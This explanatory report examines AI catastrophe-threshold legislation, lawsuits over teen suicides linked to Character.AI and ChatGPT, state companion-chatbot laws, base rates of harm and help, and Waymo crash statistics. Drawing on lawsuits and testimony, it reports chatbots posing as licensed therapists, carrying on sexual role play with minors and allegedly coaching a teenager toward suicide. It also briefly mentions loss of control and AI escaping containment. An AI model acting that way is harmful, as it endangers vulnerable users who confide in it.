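A California law requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks but sets no particular standard for them to meet, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model, meaning one of the largest, that kills or injures even one person.

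A third use of such a threshold was in an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would protect developers from liability for very large disasters. OpenAI supported the bill. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed it and that an Anthropic official called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

| Law or bill | Threshold | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Deciding which risks developers must assess and disclose |
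| Illinois's SB 3444 | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Shielding developers from liability for harm on that scale |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent risk to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | Allowing the government to seek an order blocking a model |

The phrase "free kills" would be less unfair to the Illinois bill, although that bill would have excused only the largest disasters.

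### Whether the threshold makes sense

A threshold has advantages. Governments need some way to separate emergencies from the ordinary harms that courts and regulators already handle, and a published number is easier to challenge than an official's private judgement. Blocking a model can also hurt those who rely on it, including patients and hospitals. If the power to block models had no limits, a government could use a minor accident as an excuse to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic's framework therefore proposed limits on official discretion and equal treatment of developers whose models have similar abilities.

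A threshold designed for disclosure may not be right for blocking a product. If California's disclosure threshold is too low, some companies write unnecessary reports. If a blocking threshold is too low, people lose a useful product, and if it is too high, people may die. This difference could justify a blocking threshold higher or lower than California's, but it doesn't justify simply copying California's.

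The reported threshold also sets how bad a disaster must be and how soon it must threaten, but not how likely it must be. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people, and another will almost certainly kill 40. The expected number of deaths is 100 for the first and about 40 for the second. The second model falls below the threshold of 50 however certain the deaths are, while whether the first crosses it depends on whether a judge thinks a 1% chance is enough. Requiring the risk to be imminent is also a problem for biological weapons, because the model may have already given its help by the time an attack is close.

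The most detailed criticism of the draft, in Hashim's (2026) *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, was mainly about the procedure for blocking a model and barely relied on the threshold number. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Encode had sponsored SB 53, which has a threshold of 50 people, so it was objecting to how the draft used its threshold rather than to having one.

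Hashim also criticised the draft for overriding state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and for preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Commerce could not set standards for the evaluators, who would certify themselves. Lowering the threshold from 50 people to five would solve none of these problems. Hashim did praise the draft's provisions on company security and AI systems that escape containment.

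Anthropic said the draft represented the proposals in its framework, but the two only partly match. The framework listed court enforcement as one of several options and suggested exploring licences for evaluators. It also said that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal system was at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

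Tetlock's research offers a plausible reason why the number made the headlines and the rules for the court did not. People need some knowledge of administrative law to be angry about judicial deference, but not to be angry about 50 deaths. A number is also easier to fit in a headline, and nobody has tested which explanation is right. Readers who saw only the headlines would have learned about the part of the bill that most resembled existing law, and little about the parts that differed from it.

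The threshold also leaves out most of the people whose stories have shaped the public debate. SB 53 counts casualties from a single incident, and under a federal law that did the same, separate suicides could not be added together to reach 50. Anthropic's draft would leave such deaths to other laws, since it explicitly preserves the states' power to protect children from chatbots.

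## Case records: deaths linked to chatbots and people who credit chatbots with saving them

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by September 2026 twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, programs that keep up a continuing, human-like relationship with a user. Bereaved parents have been the best-known witnesses in the debate over regulating chatbots. People who say a chatbot kept them alive or found an illness their doctors had missed have mostly told their stories to journalists and researchers, or at product launches.

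### Three teenagers and the lawsuits over their deaths

Juliana Peralta died before Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, the other two best-known teenagers in these cases, but became publicly known after them. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, sued almost two years after her death, when the Setzer and Raine families had already gone to court.

| | Age | Died | Chatbot | Family sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Peralta, Colorado | 13 | November 2023 | Character.AI | September 2025 |
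| Sewell Setzer III, Florida | 14 | February 2024 | Character.AI | October 2024 |
| Adam Raine, California | 16 | April 2025 | ChatGPT | August 2025 |

Character.AI lets people talk to bots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, testified to senators about his use of it in September 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee printed her testimony in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). She said that the bots engaged him in sexual role play and posed as romantic partners and licensed psychotherapists. When he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human or that he should get help.

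Montoya similarly alleges that Juliana told a chatbot more than 50 times that she wanted to take her life, and that it neither offered a resource nor alerted anyone. Montoya's lawsuit states that Juliana died less than three months after opening an account, according to Kiowa County Press' *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn’t do enough to protect kids*.

Character.AI argued in Garcia's case that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground at such an early stage. Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders, was also a defendant. In January 2026, the two companies agreed in principle to settle several of the families' lawsuits, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. According to ABC17 News, which could not immediately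 learn the terms, they settled Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. No jury therefore decided whether a chatbot caused Sewell's death.

Character.AI also added pop-up messages directing users to mental health resources, and in October 2025 it announced that people under 18 could no longer hold open-ended conversations with its bots. It filed for bankruptcy on 13 October 2026. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) notes that the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties and that it also faced much larger competitors, so the lawsuits may have been only part of the reason. Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for some of the company's intellectual property.

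Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), his father, Matthew Raine, told senators that ChatGPT had coached Adam towards suicide for months. The suit claims wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. It also alleges that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

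On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI conceded in a post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its systems had sometimes failed to block content because they underestimated how serious it was, and that it needed to make its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. In court, it disputed the family's allegations, according to a law firm's page, *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*. In a November 2025 filing, it argued that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death, that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use. The concession and the defense are compatible, since a safeguard can fail without causing a death. But a chatbot could recommend help 100 times and still do harm in the rest of the conversation.

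The Raines' claims remain undecided. Ethan Schulman, a San Francisco judge, is handling their suit together with many others. In July 2026 there were about two dozen suits, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August, Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*).

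*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints against the company over two days in October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. States can usually win such a claim without proving that the product caused any particular death, so their task is easier than the Raines'. Another suit, by the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026), concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

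### From testimony to law

Senators at the September 2025 hearing said that the families' stories had influenced them. Richard Durbin, a Democrat, said earlier testimony from "real people" had brought a distant issue "close to home" and helped to unite the committee's most liberal and most conservative members. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairing the hearing, said he had invited company representatives, but none came. The five witnesses were three parents and two experts, and none was there to describe being helped by a chatbot.

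The testimony also contained information useful for writing a law. A Texas mother, appearing as Jane Doe, said that Character.AI had forced her family into private arbitration under a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. Even someone who felt nothing for her son could learn from her account that fine print may keep a family out of court. Durbin's proposed AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue AI companies for harm.

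The Senate Judiciary Committee later voted unanimously for the GUARD Act, a chatbot regulation bill championed by Hawley. Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* credits the families' testimony for the vote. That is plausible, although in research on episodic framing, stories about individuals sometimes lowered support for a policy. Bills to protect children are popular anyway, and nobody can know how the committee would have voted without the parents.

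California acted before Congress when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise be misled, to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Garcia supported the bill. A state senator had introduced it in January 2025, months before Adam Raine died, so his death didn't prompt it, but his case was in the news when the legislature passed it.

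Other states followed quickly. Legislators had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Tobey and colleagues reviewed twelve state laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help. Ten give minors extra protection, such as limits on sexual content or on designs that encourage emotional dependence.

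In Colorado, politicians used Juliana Peralta's story to strengthen a bill that her mother, Montoya, wanted them to reject. Montoya told a House committee in spring 2026 that "no bill is better than this bill". She and other opponents objected that it required only "reasonable measures" against some harms, and that an amendment protecting "minor account holders" would leave out children who used an adult's account. The committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 3. In May, Senator Kyle Mullica cited Juliana's death in support of an amendment requiring chatbots to shut down sexually explicit conversations. The amendment passed, and so did the bill, by 24 votes to 11. Montoya still asked the governor for a veto, according to the Miami Herald's *Colorado Senate approves bill regulating AI chatbots* (2026), but the bill became law.

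Mullica and Montoya agreed about what had happened to Juliana but disagreed about whether a weak law is better than none and whether companies would exploit a rule that required only "technically feasible" protections. Her story cannot settle either question. The state attorney general's proposed rules may partly settle the second, because they set out how officials would judge feasibility, partly by how well a company had tested and monitored its safeguards.

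Montoya also suspected that technology companies had shaped the bill. McQue's report for NPR in September 2026 described Google helping to write state chatbot laws while seeking exemptions from them. Earlier that year, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* had compared the Colorado bill with similar ones in Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could benefit Google and Meta. The bills also restricted lawsuits by victims, in some cases leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing.

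Parents and advocates went further, arguing that Google lobbyists wrote the Colorado bill, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*. The similar wording makes some coordination likely but does not establish who wrote what. One argument for the narrower definitions of a minor comes from the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, which told Transformer that companies cannot verify a user's age without invading privacy.

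A company can thus support a law associated with a child's death while weakening the parts that would cost it most. Voters who know only that legislators passed a chatbot law after a teenager's death cannot tell whether the law would have covered her.

### People who say a chatbot helped them

Pierre Cote, who runs an AI consultancy in Quebec, spent years on waiting lists for treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder and depression. He built his own chatbot therapist and told Reuters in August 2025 that it had saved his life. Cote has a professional interest in AI, and the families suing OpenAI have a financial interest in their cases. Both interests are reasons for caution, though neither shows that anyone is lying.

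The best-known study of people who credit chatbots with saving them is *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* by Maples, Cerit and colleagues, published in 2024. They surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty of the students, about 3%, reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts or stopped them from attempting suicide. The students weren't asked about this, so others may have had the same experience and not mentioned it.

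With a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 4%. That interval accounts only for chance variation, and the selection of participants is a more serious problem. The researchers surveyed people who had used Replika for at least a month, which excluded anyone who had found it upsetting and quit in the first week, and anyone who had died. The study also had no comparison group of lonely students without Replika, some of whom would have got through a crisis with the help of a friend, a helpline or time.

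Stories about diagnosis are often easier to check. In 2023, the American television programme *Today* reported on Alex, a boy with chronic pain whose mother, Courtney, had taken him to 17 doctors over three years. She typed the notes from his MRI into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue attaches the spinal cord to the spine and restricts its movement. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis and operated.

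AI companies also present people who credit chatbots with helping them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 19 days before the Raines filed their lawsuit, Altman brought Carolina Millon on stage. Millon, whose husband worked for OpenAI, had been diagnosed with three cancers. She described using ChatGPT to understand a biopsy report and to decide about radiotherapy when her doctors disagreed.

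OpenAI chose Millon because her experience reflected well on its product, just as campaigners choose witnesses whose experiences support a bill. Her account is good evidence that a patient can use a chatbot to take part in a difficult decision, but it does not show that she chose the better treatment, because nobody knows how she would have fared with the other one.

### What one case can prove

A single well-documented case can prove that something is possible, and often show how it happens. A transcript can show that a teenager confided suicidal thoughts to a fictional character and that the program carried on with the role play, both of which someone might have doubted before Garcia's lawsuit. Alex's case likewise shows that a chatbot can suggest a correct diagnosis that many doctors have missed.

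Knowing how a harm happened helps engineers and legislators see where to intervene. If a safeguard weakens as a conversation gets longer, a company can test long conversations. If a bot claims to be a licensed therapist, a state can prohibit such claims, as several have.

It is harder to establish what would have happened without the chatbot. Suicide usually has several causes, and a teenager who confides in a chatbot for months may already be in serious trouble. A transcript records what the chatbot wrote, but not what the teenager would have done otherwise. People who credit a chatbot with their survival can also only guess what they would have done without it.

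The evidence on this point is stronger in Alex's case than in most. He had seen 17 doctors over three years without getting the diagnosis, which is reasonable evidence that he would not have received it soon by the usual route, though another doctor might have found it. Most accounts of suicides, or of people saved from suicide, include no similar record of failed alternatives.

Cases also cannot show how often something happens, because people do not come forward at random. Jane Doe told the senators that learning about Megan Garcia had given her the courage to sue. Publicity therefore produces more known cases even if harm is no more frequent, and a rise from two dozen lawsuits to 50 may reflect earlier news coverage, more active lawyers or more people being harmed. Press coverage of remarkable diagnoses could likewise encourage more patients to report theirs. Few patients would contact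 a journalist to report that a chatbot had suggested the wrong disease and delayed them by a month.

Claims of harm are likely to be better documented than claims of help, because a death can lead to a lawsuit in which lawyers obtain the chat records and the company must respond. No one cross-examines users who say a chatbot helped them survive. But these users can describe their experience, which someone who died cannot, so claims of help are likely to come with better first-hand accounts.

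### Building a base rate from OpenAI's figures

In October 2025, OpenAI published the largest set of figures on the subject in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the figure of more than 800 million weekly users in Çelebi's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025).

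This number measures distress among users, not harm caused by the chatbot. Many of these people would have been suicidal anyway, and some may have turned to ChatGPT for that reason. The number also can't be compared with the 3% in the Replika study, which counted students who had ever been helped.

The figure is uncertain even as a measure of distress. OpenAI says that these conversations are rare and hard to detect, that its estimates may change materially, and that it must accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000 of every million users are planning suicide and the system detects 700 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.08% of everyone else, that adds 799 people. The system would then flag 1,499 people, or 0.15% of users, but more than half of them would be false alarms, and it would miss 300 people in danger.

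To estimate harm, researchers would next need to know how often ChatGPT replied badly. OpenAI says its updates cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but does not give the starting rate. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one reply, the first drop would leave 84,000 bad replies a week and the second 4,200.

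OpenAI does give absolute rates for a set of more than 1,000 test conversations, in which the new model behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor. The remaining 9% doesn't carry over to the 1.2 million, because OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that its models were likely to handle badly. What counts as a bad reply is also in dispute, since the clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

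Readers can make the same mistake with campaigners' figures. A supporter of the Colorado bill told legislators that researchers posing as minors on Character.AI had encountered a harmful interaction every five minutes over 50 hours of conversation. That implies about 600 harmful interactions, which is strong evidence that the safeguards were poor. But adults looking for failures may talk to a chatbot differently from children, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary users come to harm.

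The largest gap is that OpenAI did not report how many of the flagged users later sought help, attempted suicide or died, and it may have no way to find out. It also did not say how many were children, although most of the bills are about children.

Without data on outcomes, coincidence is hard to rule out. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly nine in every 100,000. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year, nearly 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on them, though the true number would depend on their ages and countries. So the fact that someone used ChatGPT before dying is very weak evidence that it contributed. The families base their case on the content of the conversations, which is much better evidence.

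If ChatGPT raised or lowered the suicide rate among its users by even 1%, that would mean about 720 more or fewer deaths a year. No one could tell from fifty lawsuits or thousands of testimonials whether the rate had gone up or down because of ChatGPT.

The new laws may provide some of the missing information. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Supporters of a Colorado bill promoted it by describing the deaths of a 16-year-old and a 14-year-old. That bill would also require reports on how often a chatbot flags suicidal or self-harming behaviour, according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Bills to Establish Guardrails for AI Chatbots, AI in Healthcare Pass Committee*. Like OpenAI's figures, these would be counts of conversations, and they would not show what would have happened to users without the chatbots.

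Researchers might get closer to the counterfactual by comparing changes in teenagers' emergency visits for self-harm between states whose chatbot laws took effect in 2026 and states whose laws take effect in 2027. But companies may introduce the same safeguards nationwide, and the effect may be too small to detect. Still, the comparison would include teenagers whom chatbots had helped as well as those they had harmed, without relying on anyone to come forward.

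### Moral panic or a duty of care

Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, urges policymakers to avoid "moral panic" about chatbots. The phrase usually means public alarm out of proportion to a threat. Ambrose argues that every new technology prompts legislators to protect children, and that they are now copying ineffective social media rules, such as age checks and outright bans. In Ambrose's view, these rules would cut children off from useful tools and inconvenience adults.

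However, Ambrose directs the charge of panic at particular remedies, and accepts in the same report that child suicides, shootings and radicalisation "establish a clear need for effective chatbot regulations". The report recommends parental controls, more research, rules for conversations in which a child expresses suicidal thoughts, and an optional setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's.

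In *It's Time for Accountability* (30 November 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls on Congress to impose a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. Companies would have to test their chatbots for child safety and publish the results. The group argues that firms can quietly abandon voluntary promises, and that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards if only the large companies behave well. It also cites Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026 because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

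Neither side can show whether the alarm is proportionate. To prove that it is a panic, ITIF would need evidence that the harm is small, which OpenAI's figures do not provide. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that 86% of children aged 9 to 17 use or interact with AI and concludes that "the scale of potential harm is massive". But that figure measures exposure, so it would be just as high if chatbots were harmless, and it could equally be used to argue that the potential benefit is massive.

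The individual cases are more relevant to a duty of care than to the question of panic. A harm is foreseeable if a company has reason to expect it, and one case can be enough to provide that reason. After the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, no chatbot company can plausibly call such conversations unforeseeable.

Case records aren't enough to decide which precautions are reasonable. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution should be taken when its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If we value a statistical life at $10 million, a measure that lowers each user's yearly risk of death by one in ten million is worth up to $1 per user per year. Showing a crisis line to someone who mentions suicide costs far less than that, so it would pass Hand's test even if it very rarely saved anyone. Barring all minors from chatbots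 has a much larger burden, which includes any help they would lose, and whether it is justified depends on how often chatbots harm and help them.

This may explain the wide agreement on crisis procedures, which all twelve state laws require and ITIF also favours in some form. The deaths are enough evidence for an inexpensive safeguard against the failure they revealed. To justify a ban, legislators would need to know how often chatbots harm and help people, which neither the families nor the grateful users can tell them.

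## Driverless cars: a case where harms and benefits can both be counted

Nobody knows how often chatbots harm or help people, but researchers can count the crashes Waymo's driverless cars have, divide by the miles driven and compare that rate with human drivers' rate. On city streets, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance.

Even so, observers can identify the people Waymo's cars hurt, such as a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, but not the people who avoid injury because of the cars.

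### Three serious crashes instead of 58

The latest figures from Waymo run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The human benchmark is the crash rate of average local drivers on surface streets (roads other than freeways). The benchmark and Waymo's count both include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

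Waymo publishes the percentage reduction in crashes and the number avoided, from which readers can calculate how many happened. Its results to March 2026 showed 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than expected with human drivers, or 47 fewer. Human drivers would therefore have had 47 ÷ 0.94 = 50 such crashes, and Waymo had three. By June the reduction was 95%, or 55 fewer, which means human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo still had three.

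| Type of crash | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Expected | Observed | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The intervals here are approximate because they assume that crashes are independent and that the human rate is known exactly. If Waymo's true average over this distance were 8.8 serious crashes, it would have three or fewer by luck only 2.5% of the time. If the average were 0.6, it would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing 0.6 and 8.8 by 58 gives a range of 1% to 15% of the human rate.

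The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to luck. The count of three could still rise, because Waymo uses police reports to confirm that an injury was serious and marks a case as unknown until it has the report. But even with three more serious crashes, the reduction would be about 90%.

### Disputes over the benchmark

A company that measures its own safety has a stake in the result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the independent study that found 68% fewer crashes, was published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Robotaxi companies had to report scrapes that most human drivers would never mention to the police, so Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one.

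Driverless Waymos had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles. The confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes. The human average is based on a different mix of cities from Waymo's driving, but adjusting for this hardly changes the result. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's miles there gives about 192 expected crashes, a reduction of 67%.

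The choice of benchmark matters much more to the number of crashes avoided. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area, and their data cover a different period. Yet both comparisons show a large reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, 90% by Waymo's figures and 76% by those of Teoh and colleagues.

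Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, is less impressed. In a reply to a reader, he called Waymo's claims "overstated" and added that they would not apply to other companies even if true. He is clearly right about the other companies, since they publish little or no mileage and nobody can calculate their crash rates. Even Teoh and colleagues had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, though federal rules require the company to report its crashes.

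The average for human drivers also includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so a car could beat the average and still be worse than a careful driver. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are. Its cars are also newer than most, which might explain some of the difference. But a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found 90% fewer injury claims than for human drivers of recent models, close to the 92% reduction relative to all human drivers.

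The estimate of 841 injury crashes avoided assumes that every Waymo mile replaced a mile of human driving, but robotaxis drive empty between passengers, and some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. About half of the 64 crashed Waymos in the institute's study had nobody inside. If only half of Waymo's miles replaced human driving, human drivers would have had 512 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo would have prevented 329. Robotaxi trips that replace no human driving add some crashes even if they add little to traffic, so Waymo is wrong to argue that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before robotaxis caused a net increase in crashes.

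### Too few miles to measure deaths

Nearly 40,000 people a year die on American roads, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, or 3.4 deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet as deadly as the average driver would have no deaths over that distance about one time in thirty, and seven or fewer about 98% of the time. A fleet half as deadly would average 1.7 deaths. With numbers this small, it would usually be impossible to tell the two fleets apart.

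The national rate is a crude comparison because it includes rural roads and freeways. It also counts people killed, while Waymo's figures count vehicles in crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two vehicles in a fatal crash. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

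Westword, a Denver newspaper, reported three fatal crashes involving Waymo, none considered Waymo's fault. One was in Dallas in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover. If the other two happened during the 271 million miles in those figures, Waymo had two fatal crashes where about six were expected. The confidence interval runs from 96% fewer than expected to 20% more, so the difference could be due to chance.

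Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to report a separate result for deaths. It points to simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own model. An advocate who presents a 95% reduction in serious crashes as a 95% reduction in deaths goes beyond the evidence.

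### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school and was now empty. A girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road between that car and a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

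In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo said the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Using a computer model, Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 6 mph it has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph. The safety board's preliminary account does not give an impact speed or determine the cause.

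A typical headline was Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). It was accurate, but someone who read only the headline would not learn that the injuries were minor, that the girl had run out from behind an SUV, or whether a human driver would have done better.

College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* reports that defenders of the technology saw the same event as proof of its safety. But Waymo claimed only that its car hit the child more slowly than a human driver would have, not that it saved the child, and most pedestrians survive being hit at 14 mph. The claim also depends on Waymo's own model, which assumes that the human driver would have been travelling at the same speed.

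Koopman's main objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* is that this comparison begins only when the child comes into view. A careful driver who saw double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off time would already have slowed down. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, took up the same issue in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened an investigation into whether the car had shown "appropriate caution".

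A rough calculation supports Koopman. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it covers. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the squared speed by 17² − 6² = 253. A car starting at 15 mph has a squared speed of only 15² = 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached her. The speed limit rose from 15 mph to 25 mph about 40 feet before the point of impact.

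This assumes the girl would have appeared at the same distance from the slower car, and it uses Waymo's rounded speeds. The car was also well under the limit, and many human drivers might have been going faster. Measuring how fast people drive on that street at drop-off time would help settle the matter better than the headline or the reply.

### Faults that an average can hide

Koopman also criticises Waymo's cars for driving past stopped school buses, and estimates from the available data that they are perhaps ten times worse at stopping for them than human drivers. Waymo says its cars are better than human drivers around school buses and that none of the reported violations led to a collision.

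If Koopman is right, Waymo's overall record would barely show it. Suppose that 0.1 of the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers would come from passing stopped school buses. If Waymo's cars had ten times as many of these crashes, that would add 0.9 of a crash. Waymo's overall reduction would still be about 93%, even though children at bus stops would face ten times the danger.

Koopman expects the public to compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time, while conceding that this is not the best approach "on a purely utilitarian basis". Anyone who applied this test strictly would condemn a fleet that prevented 55 serious crashes but caused one that a human driver would have avoided. Waymo can correct how its cars behave around school buses and still prevent crashes elsewhere, so its good average does not excuse leaving the fault uncorrected.

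### When a human driver strikes first

Late on 7 August 2026, a man was crossing a Dallas street outside a crosswalk when a human driver hit him and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo. He died in hospital. The Waymo was empty and had slowed, according to Alvarez (2026) in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

News outlets described the same death differently. CBS News' headline, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), gave the order of events, but FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* left it out. Someone who saw only the FOX 4 headline might easily blame the robotaxi. Waymo counts a crash like this in its cars' record regardless of fault, just as it would for a human driver in the second vehicle. That is fair when comparing rates, but it makes the total number of "fatal crashes involving Waymo" a poor guide to how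 many deaths its cars have caused.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, which Teoh and colleagues say probably injured her further. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information, and General Motors later gave up on robotaxis.

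A human driver started both crashes, but in San Francisco the robotaxi then dragged a person trapped under it, which few human drivers would do. A table of crash rates would count this as a single injury crash. Only the details revealed that the software could move a car with someone trapped underneath, a fault that engineers could look for and correct. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. Crash rates depend on companies reporting their crashes honestly, so the case is also a reason to audit those rates, though it is not evidence that Waymo has misreported anything.

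### Off the freeways

In November 2026, California restricted Waymo even though there was no victim. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that its cars hit nothing.

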